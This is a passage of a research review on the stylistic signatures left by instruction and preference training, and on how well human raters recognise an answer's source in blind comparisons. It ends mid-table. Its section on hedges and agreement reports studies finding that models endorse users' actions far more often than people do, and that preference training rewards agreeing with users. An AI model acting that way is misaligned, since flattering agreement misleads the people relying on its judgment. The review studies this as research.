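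Eberstadt (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, had eight base models and their instruction-tuned versions each write a reply in place of a person's in a dialogue. In all eight pairs, the tuned version's reply shared more grammatical constructions with the message it was answering than the base version's did. The tuned models' replies also overlapped more with unrelated messages, and the gap between their overlap with the real message and with unrelated ones was smaller than for the base models. A rater who noticed the resemblance would probably be noticing the tuned models' general habits of construction rather than adaptation to the user's grammar.

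### Length and layout

Long answers are among the most visible signs of a preference-trained model, and training on preference data encourages them because the preferred answers tend to be longer. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) examined about 50,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena. The preferred answers averaged 192 words, 20% more than the rejected ones, which averaged 160. In AlpacaEval, an automated test of how well models follow instructions, the preferred answers were 36% longer when GPT-4 was the judge. Some of the longer answers may have won because they included more useful content.

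Models from different developers format their answers differently. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4o tended to bold the key point of each numbered item and add headings, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote many answers with neither. Gemini used far more italics than the other chat models, and Gemma used far more than the other open models. Google makes both, so the heavy use of italics seems to be a trait of the company's models.

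Later training doesn't always add formatting. In an experiment reported in *The Last Fingerprint* (2026), the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B each wrote essays on ten topics. The base version produced 28 markdown features in 8,186 words, and the instruct version produced 5 in 9,241. The base version also used four em dashes, which many people associate with AI writing, while the instruct version used none. Four is too few to conclude much from, since all four would land in the base version's essays about 5% of the time even if both versions used dashes at the same rate. The markdown counts are more persuasive evidence that bullet points and headings don't always reveal the more heavily trained model. The task probably matters, since lists are more natural in answers to practical questions than in essays.

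### Hedges, refusals and agreement

People often complain that chat models hedge, but researchers have measured hedging much less than vocabulary or layout. Sun and colleagues had four language models describe how GPT-4o's answers differed from Claude's without knowing which was which. One, itself a Claude model, described Claude's answers as cautious, with frequent references to the source material and disclaimers about its limits. The other three called Claude's answers direct or concise and did not mention caution. Whether Claude seemed to hedge more than GPT-4o therefore depended on the judge, and none of the judges counted hedges.

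Some evidence suggests that models become more confident after training. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested two families of open models, Zephyr and Tülu 3, on 22,267 questions at each of several successive training stages. It reports that confident errors increased from the base model to the instruction-tuned model and again after DPO. In Tülu 3, they increased further after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers. These results concern how strongly a model favors a wrong answer, which may not show in its wording. A model can become more certain of its mistakes while also learning to add hedges such as "it is important to consult a professional."

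A researcher cannot assume that the preference-trained version of a model hedges more than the version it is compared with. Counting phrases such as "may", "it depends" and "I'm not able to" in a few hundred answers from each would show which of the two hedges more.

Refusals are probably most revealing when the reference is a base model. A base model has not been trained to decline dangerous requests politely, so a single polite refusal would almost identify the source. An instruction-tuned reference may have learned to refuse in the same way from its example answers, in which case the rater learns little from a refusal.

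Agreement with the user is better documented. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study by Cheng and colleagues in which 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, and work by Sharma and colleagues in which answers that matched a user's stated view often earned higher preference ratings. Training on such ratings would likely produce a model that agrees too readily. Wu and colleagues distinguish this kind of agreement from stock praise, because a model can call a question excellent and still correct the user, or agree with a false claim in a single plain sentence.

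### How preference training amplifies a style

A small preference among raters can become a large difference in the model's output. RLHF rewards answers that score well and penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point. If training reached its mathematical optimum, the probability of an answer y would be

P(y) = P₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where P₀ is the reference model's probability for the answer, r is the reward, β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. DPO has the same optimum, with a reward that is implicit in the preference data. Now suppose that answers with a certain feature earn δ more reward than otherwise equal answers without it. Then

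odds of the feature after training = odds before training × exp(δ / β)

If raters prefer the feature 52.4% of the time, the reward difference in the Bradley-Terry model is about 0.096. With β at 0.1, the value Zhang and colleagues used for DPO, the odds of the feature appearing rise by a factor of 2.6, which would take it from 10% of answers to about 22%. A 60% preference gives a reward difference of 0.41 and multiplies the odds by 58, which would take the feature from 10% to 87% of answers. Training usually stops short of the optimum, and features rarely occur separately, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and don't predict the behavior of any particular model.

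The same arithmetic reduces variety. Suppose a model uses five openings equally often, and one earns 0.3 more reward than the others, enough to win 57% of comparisons against them. At the optimum, with the same β, the model uses that opening 83% of the time, and the chance that two answers begin the same way rises from 20% to 70%. This makes the source easier to recognize, because a rater who has learned the opening from one answer will soon see it again.

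Some measurements are consistent with reduced variety, though they don't isolate preference training. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, some of the texts from an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3.5 Turbo had almost the same values on two of the scales. Sun and colleagues found that two answers from one chat model to the same prompt shared more words than answers from two different models (0.66 versus 0.50 on a measure of word overlap). That shows consistency within a model, but not how consistent the model was before preference training.

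To test the amplification directly, Zhang and colleagues first built 200 pairs of answers for each feature, identical except for that feature, and gave them to several automated judges. An unbiased judge would choose the version with the feature half the time. GPT-4 Turbo chose it 89.5% of the time for bold type and 75.75% for lists. A reward model, which RLHF uses in place of human raters, chose it 95.5% of the time for bold type and 68.5% for lists, but only 15% for emojis. The direction of a bias can therefore depend on the judge, so preference training need not push every model toward the same style.

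They then showed that a small amount of data can create such a bias. A reward model trained on data stripped of the relevant formatting preferred lists 51% of the time. Adding examples that favored lists, equal to 0.7% of the data, raised that figure to 77.5%. The same proportion of examples favoring bold type raised the preference for bold type from 57.5% to 88%.

Finally, they used these reward models to train language models. DPO increased the use of bold type and lists even with the reward model trained on the cleaned data, perhaps because lists tend to accompany other qualities that the reward model scored highly. The effect was stronger when the language model kept generating new answers during training for the reward model to score. After one round on 20,000 prompts, the model used about as much of the favored formatting as a model trained once on all 60,000, and later rounds added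 more. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm traditionally used for RLHF, also amplified the formatting more than one-off DPO did.

The evidence that human raters cause models to overuse certain words is much weaker. Juzek and Ward had Llama write many versions of 50 abstracts and selected 30 pairs of similar length. In each pair, one version had many of the words that Llama's instruct model overuses, and the other had few. They recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, to resemble the workforce that often rates answers for AI companies. After exclusions, 4,039 ratings remained, and 52.4% favored the version with more of these words.

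Juzek and Ward report the 52.4% preference as highly significant, but their main test treats every rating as independent, although each person gave up to 20 ratings and there were only 30 pairs. They also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between pairs, but its z value of 33.2 compares the preference with zero rather than 50%. That value implies a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4% is only 1.5 standard errors above an even split. The result fits the theory that slight preferences become large habits, but chance could also have produced it.

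In a comparison they had not planned, Juzek and Ward found that raters favored the richer version in only 46.6% of ratings when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. They suggest that the word may have stood out to raters and put them off, as "delve" seems to have done in earlier work. If so, a habit that used to help a model in comparisons could start to hurt it when enough raters associate that habit with AI.

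### Separating preference training from instruction tuning

*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that training after pretraining, as a whole, leaves a recognizable style. The researchers gave base models and their fully trained versions the same human-written openings of essays, stories, news articles, opinion pieces and scientific abstracts, and kept only continuations within 20% of the length of the human original. Pangram, a commercial detector of AI writing, flagged 9.2% of the base models' texts and 98.5% of the fully trained models' texts. GPTZero, another detector, flagged 2.9% and 84.5%, respectively.

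The training stage can therefore be recognizable even in plain continuations of similar length. Anand and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in the comparison, since the base models received raw text while the trained models received it in a chat format. When they gave both versions raw text in three model pairs, the AI-detection rate was still higher for the trained version, by 31 percentage points for Qwen2.5 7B, 51 for Llama 3.1 8B and 90 for Gemma 2 9B. The prompt format therefore explains only part of the difference.

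Anand and colleagues also tried to identify which training stage produces the style. They suppressed a component of the models' internal activity associated with the style and measured how far detection fell. In the Tülu 3 family, this reduced Pangram's detection rate on college essays by 51 points for the instruction-tuned version but had no effect after DPO. They conclude that instruction tuning contributes the most stable part of the style. However, Pangram flagged 99% of the final Tülu model's texts before any suppression, so the style was still present, and the later stages may have just made it harder to suppress.

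The well-known "not X but Y" construction does not seem to be a simple result of preference training. *Not X, but When* (2026) counts its Mandarin equivalent in answers to 1,061 prompts. Commercial models used it 2.38 to 8.68 times per 10,000 characters, compared with 0.94 in human text. Twelve open checkpoints, at the base, instruction-tuned and DPO stages, ranged from 0 to 1.41, and ten of them were below 0.5. DPO training did not bring the open models to commercial rates, though only two of the five open families included DPO checkpoints and all the open models were small. The commercial rates may come from something else that companies do, such as training on other models' text or running preference training for much longer.

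Zhang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about the preference step itself, because some of their experiments began with a model that had only been instruction-tuned and had much less formatting bias than Meta's released version. For those experiments, they deliberately biased the reward model. The experiments show that preference training can turn a bias toward bold type and lists into a visible signature, but a developer with a less biased reward model might see a much smaller change.

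### Signatures of a stage and signatures of a model

Raters can work out which training stage an answer came from by noticing features that most chat models share, such as participle clauses, abstract nouns and overused vocabulary. Juzek and Ward collected 32 words that researchers had reported as typical of language models, many from studies of ChatGPT, and found that Llama's instruct version used 28 of them more than its base version did. A rater who has used any chatbot may therefore recognize the tuned version of a model they have never seen.

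Characteristic openings, italics and the amount of bold type vary more between developers, so they are better for identifying a particular model. They help less when both answers come from versions of the same model, which may have learned the same opening from the same instruction-tuning examples. The rater then has to rely on differences in amount, such as more headings or a longer answer.

Raters' knowledge of these habits can also go out of date. Sun and colleagues collected their chat models' answers between November 2024 and February 2025, so GPT-4o's "Certainly" is weak evidence of how an OpenAI model opens an answer today. Wu and colleagues, whose review runs to October 1, 2026, found few comparable measurements of the newest models, and users' accounts include both old complaints and reports of clearer prose. OpenAI published a note in September 2026 on reducing stock terms and low-value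 detail in GPT-6 Sol and Luna. But the models that *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* covered in May 2026 still had the grammatical habits, and in October commercial models still used the "not X but Y" construction much more often than people do.

A model's habits can change while its name stays the same. On September 25, 2026, three days after releasing MiMo-V2.6-Pro, the Chinese company Xiaomi replaced it with a version meant to repeat itself less, under the same name in its API. Researchers who collected answers both before and after that date would have had two sets of signatures under one label. Recording the date of each answer, as Wu and colleagues recommend, would at least let them check for this.

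## How well human readers recognize the source

A habit of phrasing or layout can unblind a rater only if the rater notices it. Recognizing the source can mean answering any of three questions, which differ in difficulty and in the score that guessing would earn:

- Did a person or a machine write this text? With equal numbers of each, guessing is right 50% of the time.
- Which machine wrote it? With four candidates, guessing is right 25% of the time.
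- Which training stage of one model did it come from? With two versions, chance is 50% again.

Whether a before-and-after comparison is really blind depends on whether readers can tell if an answer was written before or after the training. Nearly all the experiments with people test whether they can tell AI writing from human writing. Those results don't carry over, because a reader can be excellent at spotting AI writing and still have no idea which of two AI answers came from the later version.

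### Human or machine

In a 2021 study, ordinary readers did no better than chance at telling the best machine text of the time from human text. For *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues recruited 780 people through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person read five passages of about 100 words (stories, local news or recipes), some written by people and some by one of two OpenAI models, GPT-2 or the newer GPT-3. Readers were right 57.9% of the time with GPT-2 and 49.9% with GPT-3. Those in the GPT-3 experiments called about two-thirds of the passages human and were about as confident as those in the GPT-2 experiments.

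Clark and colleagues briefly trained readers with written advice, three practice passages with the answers explained, or three side-by-side pairs. Only the practice passages significantly improved accuracy, to about 55%.

The GPT-3 in that study was a base model that imitated three human-written samples, and it had no chatbot habits for readers to recognize. Since then, many people have also started reading chatbot prose every day.

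Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, showed how much experience with AI text can matter. They gave five freelancers 60 nonfiction articles, half from American newspapers and magazines and half written by GPT-4o with the same titles and similar lengths. Four of the freelancers either didn't use language models or used them only for tasks other than writing. These four labeled 56.7% of the AI articles and about 52% of the human ones as AI-generated, which is close to guessing, yet their average confidence was 4.03 out of 5. The fifth, who edited AI text every day, classified almost every article correctly.

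The researchers then recruited four more people with backgrounds like the fifth reader's. Together with the fifth reader, they caught an average of 92.7% of the AI articles in the same set of 60 and wrongly flagged 3.3% of the human ones. Nobody had trained these five readers or told them which answers were right. They then read 240 more articles, including some paraphrased GPT-4o articles and some by o1-pro, a reasoning model that was new at the time. For the last batch, the researchers also gave o1-pro a guidebook of the clues the readers used and told it to avoid them.

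| Reader | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro, avoiding clues | Human articles wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.7% | 100% | 100% | 96.7% | 90.0% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 96.7% | 80.0% | 86.7% | 90.0% | 86.7% | 12% |
| 3 | 86.7% | 100% | 93.3% | 16.7% | 0% | 2% |
| 4 | 90.0% | 96.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| 5 | 93.3% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 1.3% |
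| Majority of five | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96.7% | 100% | 0% |

The readers' majority vote was wrong on one of 300 articles. But raters normally judge alone, and individual readers' accuracy on the same articles ranged from 79% to 96%. Paraphrasing barely affected the readers' accuracy. Reader 3 did badly on o1-pro's articles because they used contractions and slang, which this reader took as signs of a human writer.

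No one seems to have directly replicated the result with a larger panel of experienced readers. Later studies of broader groups have found much weaker performance. In *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), 1,054 people made 2,318 judgments of news texts and could not reliably tell the work of six language models from human writing.

Readers did somewhat better in *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026). They labeled 43.0% of the AI-altered posts as AI, compared with about 22% of the human posts, so they could tell the two apart to some extent, though they tended strongly to assume a human author. The models in that study altered posts instead of answering questions, and the classifiers of Modarres and colleagues also did much worse on rewriting than on advice.

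Further training can remove many of the clues readers rely on. In *When Detection Fails* (2025), people identified the source of tweets with 61.2% accuracy before the model was fine-tuned and 53.9% afterwards. About 53.6% of the tweets were human, so readers who always answered "human" would have done almost as well as people did after fine-tuning. Clues that had helped readers recognize the original model's tweets misled them when they judged the fine-tuned model's.

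### Physicians and the length of answers

Dennstädt, Schmerder and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Evaluation of a Medical Large Language Model*, ran a test much closer to an ordinary rating study. Three senior radiation oncologists and OpenBioLLM-70B, a medical version of Llama 3, answered 50 questions that had come up in European clinics. Physicians rated the quality of each unlabeled answer and guessed whether a human or an AI had written it. They correctly identified the source of 78% of the clinicians' answers and 72% of the model's.

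Three-quarters of the answers came from clinicians, so a physician who marked every answer "human" would have been right 75% of the time, almost matching the physicians' overall accuracy of 76.5%. The physicians did, however, identify 36 of the model's 50 answers, all of which that strategy would have missed. They also marked about 33 of the clinicians' 150 answers as AI, so only about half of the answers they marked as AI came from the model.

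Length was probably an important clue. The researchers had told the model to be very brief, but its median answer was 35.5 words, against 16.67 for the clinicians. Dennstädt and colleagues suspect that this difference revealed which answers were the model's, and they found that physicians were less likely to recognize a clinician's answer the longer it was. The statistical evidence for this effect of length is weak (p = 0.04). They report it as an odds ratio of −0.07, but odds ratios can't be negative, so the figure is presumably a change in log-odds.

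If length was the main clue, the physicians were recognizing their colleagues' short answers as much as any machine style. Raters comparing a model's answers from before and after preference training could also use length, since the training tends to make answers longer. They would lose this clue if both versions wrote answers of similar length.

### Valid and misleading clues

A clue is valid if it occurs at different rates in the texts the reader is trying to tell apart. Clark and colleagues' readers had few valid clues. In a sample of 150 explanations, they commented on form, such as spelling and tone, nearly twice as often as on content. They cited formality, spelling errors and clarity as evidence for a human author in some cases and for a machine in others.

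Russell and colleagues asked their readers to explain every verdict, then had GPT-4o sort the explanations by type. The experienced readers mentioned vocabulary in 53.1% of explanations, sentence structure in 35.9%, grammar and punctuation in 24.8%, and originality in 23.7%. The inexperienced readers also looked at vocabulary but treated any fancy or uncommon word as a sign of AI, while the experienced readers knew which words chat models overuse. The inexperienced readers also expected people to write more grammatically than machines, when the reverse is true, and took a neutral tone as evidence of AI.

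Readers still make mistakes when they rely on valid clues. When the experienced readers wrongly flagged a human article, 31% of their explanations mentioned vocabulary, because journalists also write "crucial". Readers also miss some very strong clues. The name Emily or Sarah appeared in 63.3% of the GPT-4o articles and 70% of the Claude ones, but only one of the five readers noticed the pattern.

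Paraphrasing GPT-4o articles led the readers to mention AI vocabulary more often, in 88% of their correct explanations compared with 69.8% for the original articles.

Many of these clues would be useless if both answers came from versions of one model. A typing error or a convincingly natural quotation suggests a human author, and here there is none. Overused words and formulaic structure help only if one version uses them more than the other, and a reader who has learned to associate them with AI in general may not know which version that is.

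### Experience with chat models

The experienced readers probably do better because they knew the source of the text they learned from. Someone who uses a chatbot for writing sees thousands of sentences that they know a model produced and can compare them with their own, whereas AI text online usually isn't labeled. This explanation would fit a finding by Chein and colleagues, reviewed in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025), that greater exposure to a mixture of human and AI content did not improve detection. In their data, only fluid intelligence, the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems, was strongly associated with detection.

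Feedback seems to help for the same reason. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) reports an experiment in which 254 Czech speakers saw pairs of texts, one by a human and one by GPT-4o, and picked out the AI text. At first, they had wrong ideas about how rigid its style would be and how easy it would be to read. Those who were told immediately whether each answer was right became significantly more accurate, and their confidence matched their performance more closely. Training helped much less in the study by Clark and colleagues, but readers there had only three practice texts or pairs, and the model used had no chatbot style for them to learn.

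Domain expertise may help readers recognize the source, though less than regular use of chat models appears to in Russell and colleagues' comparison. Loth and colleagues found that self-reported domain expertise correlated with accuracy at r = 0.35, which would account for about 12% of the variation between people.

That comparison is weak because it includes only nine people. The five experienced readers used language models for tasks such as editing and copywriting, so they may have been unusually attentive to prose before they used a chatbot. Some of the four inexperienced readers also used language models, but not for writing, which suggests that the type of use matters. Separating the effect of using chat models from the effect of editing for a living would require many more readers.

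### Which machine

People do much worse when they have to name the model. In *M4GT-Bench* (Wang, Mansurov and colleagues, 2024), four groups of doctoral students and postdocs in natural language processing each studied five labeled examples, then assigned each of 43 texts to one of four sources, one of them human. Average accuracy was 21.2%, against 25% for guessing, and the best group reached 27.4%. (These percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of texts. The figures in the column labeled "precision" do, and if they are actually accuracy, the total was 39 right out of 172, or 22.7%.) Either result is consistent with guessing.

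The test was hard regardless of the readers' ability, because its five examples included at most two from any one source and the models dated from 2022 and 2023. Still, it suggests that knowing how language models work helps little in recognizing a particular one. Later guessing checks with chatbots, by Jiang and colleagues and by Ozcan and Allaf, produced scores only modestly above chance, but the samples were too small to conclude more.

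Wang and colleagues' readers also assumed that better text came from the newer model when they had to distinguish between OpenAI's davinci-003, ChatGPT and GPT-4. This strategy would cause a problem in a rating study. A rater who used it would be inferring the source from the answer's quality rather than recognizing its style, so their guess would follow their rating even if knowing the source had no influence on the rating.

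The texts contain enough information for a reader to identify their source far better than people do. The three strongest language models that Desai and colleagues tested nearly always identified the right company for texts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and their explanations cited punctuation. GPT's news articles omit the comma before "and" in a list, Claude puts spaces around its dashes, and Gemini mixes curly and straight quotation marks. A human rater checking whether an answer is correct could easily miss all of these.

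### Which training stage

No published experiment appears to have tested whether people can tell which of two answers came from the preference-trained version of a model. This gap is serious because the worry about before-and-after comparisons depends on whether raters can do this.

The nearest result comes from *Enhancing Human-Like Responses in Large Language Models* (2025), which retrained three open instruct models to sound more human. Voters then saw anonymous pairs of answers, one from a retrained model and one from its official version. They chose the retrained model's answer as more human-like in 89.6% of cases for Llama, 89.5% for Qwen and 79.6% for Mistral.

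If the voters had known that one version had been through this training, they could presumably have identified it about as often. But this case is unusually easy, because the training targeted the quality that the voters were looking for, and the official models' output sometimes included revealing phrases such as "I am just a language model". Ordinary preference training changes many things at once, and the rater may not know which to look for.

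Public blind tests of successive chat models have not measured how well readers recognize the source. After OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025 and many users complained that the new model was cold, an anonymous developer built a website where people could compare the two without labels. According to VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs GPT-4o*, the developer made both models give short, unformatted answers "because else its too easy to see which one is which". This is one person's impression, though the developer had a practical reason to look. The site recorded which answers people preferred but did not ask them to guess which model wrote each one.

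Surge AI, a company that supplies human ratings to AI developers, compared the same two models in live conversations, randomizing the labels "Model A" and "Model B" each time. Evaluators described each model's personality with 13 labels and gave an overall preference. In the procedure Surge AI describes, evaluators weren't asked to guess which model was which.

Live conversation may also make recognition easier, because raters can follow up on a suspicion. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), people who talked to an unseen partner for five minutes judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and real humans 67%. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (Rathi, Taylor and colleagues, 2024), other people read transcripts of similar conversations. These readers were less accurate than the people who had asked the questions, and did worse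 than chance overall. A model posing as a person is a special case, but raters who write their own prompts probably have a similar advantage over raters who read fixed answers.

A simple calculation shows why skill at spotting AI writing can be either very useful or almost useless for telling training stages apart. Suppose a rater asks of each answer in a pair whether it sounds like AI. If only one does, the rater names it as the preference-trained version's, and otherwise guesses. Then

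share of pairs identified correctly = ½ + ½ (h − f)

where h is the share of the preference-trained version's answers that sound like AI to this rater, and f is the share for the reference model. The result depends only on the difference between the two.

If the reference is a base model, the difference could be large. In Anand and colleagues' study, Pangram flagged 98.5% of texts from fully trained models and 9.2% of texts from base models, though the difference in prompt format accounts for part of that gap. A rater who flagged texts at those rates would correctly identify which text came from which model in about 95% of pairs.

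If the reference is an instruction-tuned model, it may sound nearly as much like AI as the later, preference-trained version. A rater who flags 95% of the later version's answers as AI and 90% of the earlier one's is very good at detecting AI writing, but would correctly identify the later version in only 52.5% of pairs. To do better, the rater would have to notice a difference in degree, such as more headings or warmer openings, and know whether preference training had increased or decreased that feature.

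### Recognizing a style without naming it

A rater can also learn that difference during the study. After a dozen pairs, they may notice that one kind of answer keeps ending with an offer of further help and the other doesn't. From then on they can tell which answers come from the same source, even if they have never heard of preference training. Assigning new letters to the answers for every question doesn't prevent this, because raters can still match the answers by style.

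A rater may notice that a text resembles AI writing without being able to explain why. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) had 21 people write opinion pieces with a chatbot, after warning about half of them that an AI detector would scan the result. For each pair of pieces, one by a warned writer and one by an unwarned writer, 251 judges chose the one "written by a human". They picked the warned writer's piece 54.13% of the time, although the two groups of texts did not differ on any feature Tabach measured, from sentence structure to pronoun use.

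Tabach concludes that the judges were responding to something his measures did not capture. He may be right, but his significance test treats all 1,999 comparisons as independent, although only 21 people wrote the texts. Two or three unusually natural writers in the warned group could have produced the result. With so few texts, he could also have missed real differences in the features he measured.

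The three strongest detectors in Desai and colleagues' study are a clearer example, although they are language models, not people. When they named an older model from the right company, they had recognized the company's style but attributed it to the wrong model.

Asking raters to name the source could miss this kind of recognition completely. For example, 20 raters might each be able to sort the answers into two groups with 90% accuracy without knowing which group came from the later version. If half of them label the groups correctly and the rest swap the labels, ten raters will score 90% and ten will score 10%. The average will be 50%, the same as under a perfect blind. Researchers would find the problem by checking individual scores or by asking raters whether two answers came from the same model.

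Raters who cannot name the model behind an answer could still carry an opinion of that model from one answer to the next, as they might if each model were always labeled with the same letter. Their judgment would then depend partly on the source.

### Choosing raters

The people who use chat models most are attractive raters because they know what a good answer looks like and may be less impressed by fluent padding than someone who rarely sees it. They are also likely to be the hardest to blind. The raters in Aledhari and colleagues' study used such systems at least 20 times a week, experience that could make them good at both judging answers and recognizing their source.

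Choosing raters who rarely use chatbots would lower the risk of recognition, but if the model is meant for regular users, the ratings may not predict what those users would prefer. Inexperienced raters can also be confident but wrong about the source, as Russell and colleagues' first four readers were. Mistaken beliefs still affect ratings, and they favor one version if the raters share them.

Russell and colleagues' results give limited support to the compromise of choosing raters who use chat models but not the family under test. Reader 2, who had never used Claude, caught only 80% of its articles and wrongly flagged 30% of the human ones in that batch. But three other readers who were also unfamiliar with Claude each caught at least 96.7%. Unfamiliarity might do more to prevent recognition when raters have to tell two versions of Claude apart, since knowing the general habits of AI writing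 would help them less, but nobody has tested this.

The number of answers each rater reads also affects recognition. Long sessions give raters more chances to learn the two styles. They may also tire people, and Loth and colleagues report that accuracy fell after about 30 texts. But their participants gave only 2.2 judgments each on average, so that finding must come from the small minority who judged that many. Using more raters for fewer answers each would limit both problems.

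Researchers can record how often each rater uses chat models, which ones, and for what. They could then check whether regular users favor the preference-trained version more than other raters do. A difference could mean either that regular users recognize the version or that they are better judges of its answers. A developer's staff are the most difficult case, because they may have spent weeks reading the new version's answers, with its name attached, before the blind comparison begins.

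## How beliefs about the source change ratings

A rater who works out where an answer came from may still judge it as they would have without knowing. An experimenter can measure the effect of the belief by keeping the text fixed and varying only what raters are told about its source. In the simplest version, everyone reads the same answer, but a random half of the raters are told it came from model A and the other half are told it came from model B, so one half receives a false label. Random assignment should make the two groups alike on average, so if their ratings differ by more than chance would explain, the label must be responsible.

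In a pairwise comparison, the experimenter swaps both labels at once. For two texts, X and Y,

label effect = P(choose X | X labeled A, Y labeled B) − P(choose X | X labeled B, Y labeled A)

The label effect is the percentage of raters who choose output X under the first labeling minus the percentage who choose it under the second. If 70% choose X under the first and 50% under the second, the label effect is 20 percentage points. If the labels have no influence, the effect is zero, however much better X is. Many experimenters add a third group that sees no labels and serves as a baseline.

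### The trouble with comparing blinded and unblinded raters

A more common design compares raters who see no labels with raters who see true labels. Its results are harder to interpret, even when both groups read the same texts.

A true label can help raters find real faults. Someone who knows that a language model wrote a summary may check it for invented facts and catch one that blinded raters missed. The lower rating would then be deserved, but it could be mistaken for bias. Falsely labeling a human-written summary "AI" avoids this problem because the summary has no machine errors to find.

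The blinded raters may also have recognized the source. The experts in Vollmer and colleagues' study did so almost every time, so true labels would have given them almost no new information. Their ratings would have been nearly the same with and without labels, even if their expectations had strongly affected both. If labeled and blinded ratings don't differ, beliefs may have no effect, or the blind may have failed.

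### Text labeled as human or AI

Much of the experimental evidence concerns the labels "human" and "AI". *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues, 2024) tested these labels on rephrased Wikipedia introductions, news summaries, and persuasive paragraphs. For each kind of writing, the researchers paired 200 human texts with versions by GPT-4o, Claude 2 and Llama 3.1 8B, and asked the models to match the human texts in length. Online crowdworkers chose the better text in each pair. Some saw no labels, some saw correct ones, and some saw swapped ones. Each condition produced 1,800 choices for each kind of writing.

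In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) ran a similar experiment on literary style. In 1947, the French writer Raymond Queneau published 99 retellings of one trivial story about a bus passenger, each in a different style. Haverals and Martin took 30 of them in English translation and had GPT-4 write its own version in each style. They asked 556 people which version matched the style better. Each person judged five pairs under the same labeling condition, and people who saw no labels saw no mention of AI. Thirteen language models made the same comparisons.

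The table gives the share of choices that went to the human-written text in the two experiments.

| Task and judges | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels | Label effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing, people | 48.8% | 64.8% | 31.6% | 33.2 points |
| Summaries, people | 45.0% | 60.8% | 23.5% | 37.3 points |
| Persuasion, people | 48.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% | 32.1 points |
| Literary style, people | 44.7% | 52.2% | 38.5% | 13.7 points |
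| Literary style, language models | 50.6% | 70.2% | 35.9% | 34.3 points |

In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, people slightly preferred the machine's text on all four tasks when the texts were unlabeled. When labels were added, a clear majority chose whichever text was labeled human. The researchers summarize this as a preference of "over 30%", which is a relative change. For rephrasing, for example, the rise from 48.8% to 64.8% is 16 percentage points, or about a third of the original share.

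The label effect on people was less than half as large in the literary experiment, although its labels were more loaded ("Human-written, by Queneau" versus "AI-generated, written by GPT-4"). The questions raters were asked may explain some of the gap. A rater deciding which passage sounds more like Cockney has something specific to check, while a rater picking the clearer summary may rely on the label. The marketplace workers may also have read less carefully. Neither experiment tested these explanations.

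Haverals and Martin's confidence intervals are about as wide as they would be if all 2,780 choices were independent. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because each person made five choices and there were only 30 pairs. But the 13.7-point effect is nearly six of their standard errors from zero, so it would probably remain statistically significant after a reasonable correction.

They also report that judges could count the same feature for or against a text depending on the author given in the label. For instance, an odd phrase might seem inventive if attributed to a novelist but like a malfunction if attributed to a machine. If beliefs work this way, asking raters to justify their scores won't remove the bias, because they can cite a real feature of the text.

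According to *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), evaluators in Fiedler and Döpke's experiments with German theses also favored text labeled as human-written, even when the label was false. Without labels, they often rated the human and AI texts as similar in quality.

### Beliefs that raters form for themselves

In all these experiments, the researchers supplied the belief about the source. When blinding fails, raters infer the source from the text themselves, and they may be less sure of it. A rater who suspects that an answer came from the later version might give that suspicion little weight. But people may also trust their own conclusion more than a label they have reason to doubt, especially if the style of the text contradicts the label.

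In Zhu and colleagues' unlabeled condition, raters first guessed which of two texts a person had written, then chose the better one. Their guesses were right 50% of the time for rephrasing and persuasion, no better than chance, and 57% of the time for summaries. Even so, Zhu and colleagues report a statistically significant relationship between a rater's guess and their preference (chi-squared of 28.4, p < 0.00001).

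This pattern could have arisen because raters' guesses swayed their choices. But raters read both texts before guessing, so they may instead have assumed that the one they liked better was human. Zhu and colleagues do not state which way the relationship ran. Their description of the test also leaves open whether a habit of picking the first text could have contributed to the pattern.

They also raise the possibility that this bias enters training. If the people who give preference judgments favor text that seems human, RLHF will reward models for seeming human. Raters in a later blind comparison could then like the trained model's style partly because earlier raters' beliefs helped shape it.

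### People told that a model was better or worse than it was

A before-and-after comparison involves two AI models, so the relevant belief is about which version wrote the answer. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) came closer to this situation in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* by misinforming people about which model they were using.

The study's 162 participants each worked with one of six models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-5, and three Claude models released between 2024 and 2025. Everyone first saw a page introducing a model from the same family, with its name, release year, and scores for reasoning, speed, and creativity. The page described the model they would actually use to 54 participants, a better one to another 54, and a worse one to the remaining 54. Someone in the second group might read about GPT-5 and then use GPT-3.5.

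The participants then used the model to recreate a picture, write a job application message, and turn sets of letters into funny acronyms. Before the session, they used a five-point scale to rate how useful and easy to use they expected the model to be, and a seven-point scale to rate how intelligent it seemed. Afterward, they used the same scales to rate it based on their experience.

| Description of the model | Usefulness and ease, before use | Intelligence, before use |
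|---|---|---|
| Overstated | 4.21 | 5.46 |
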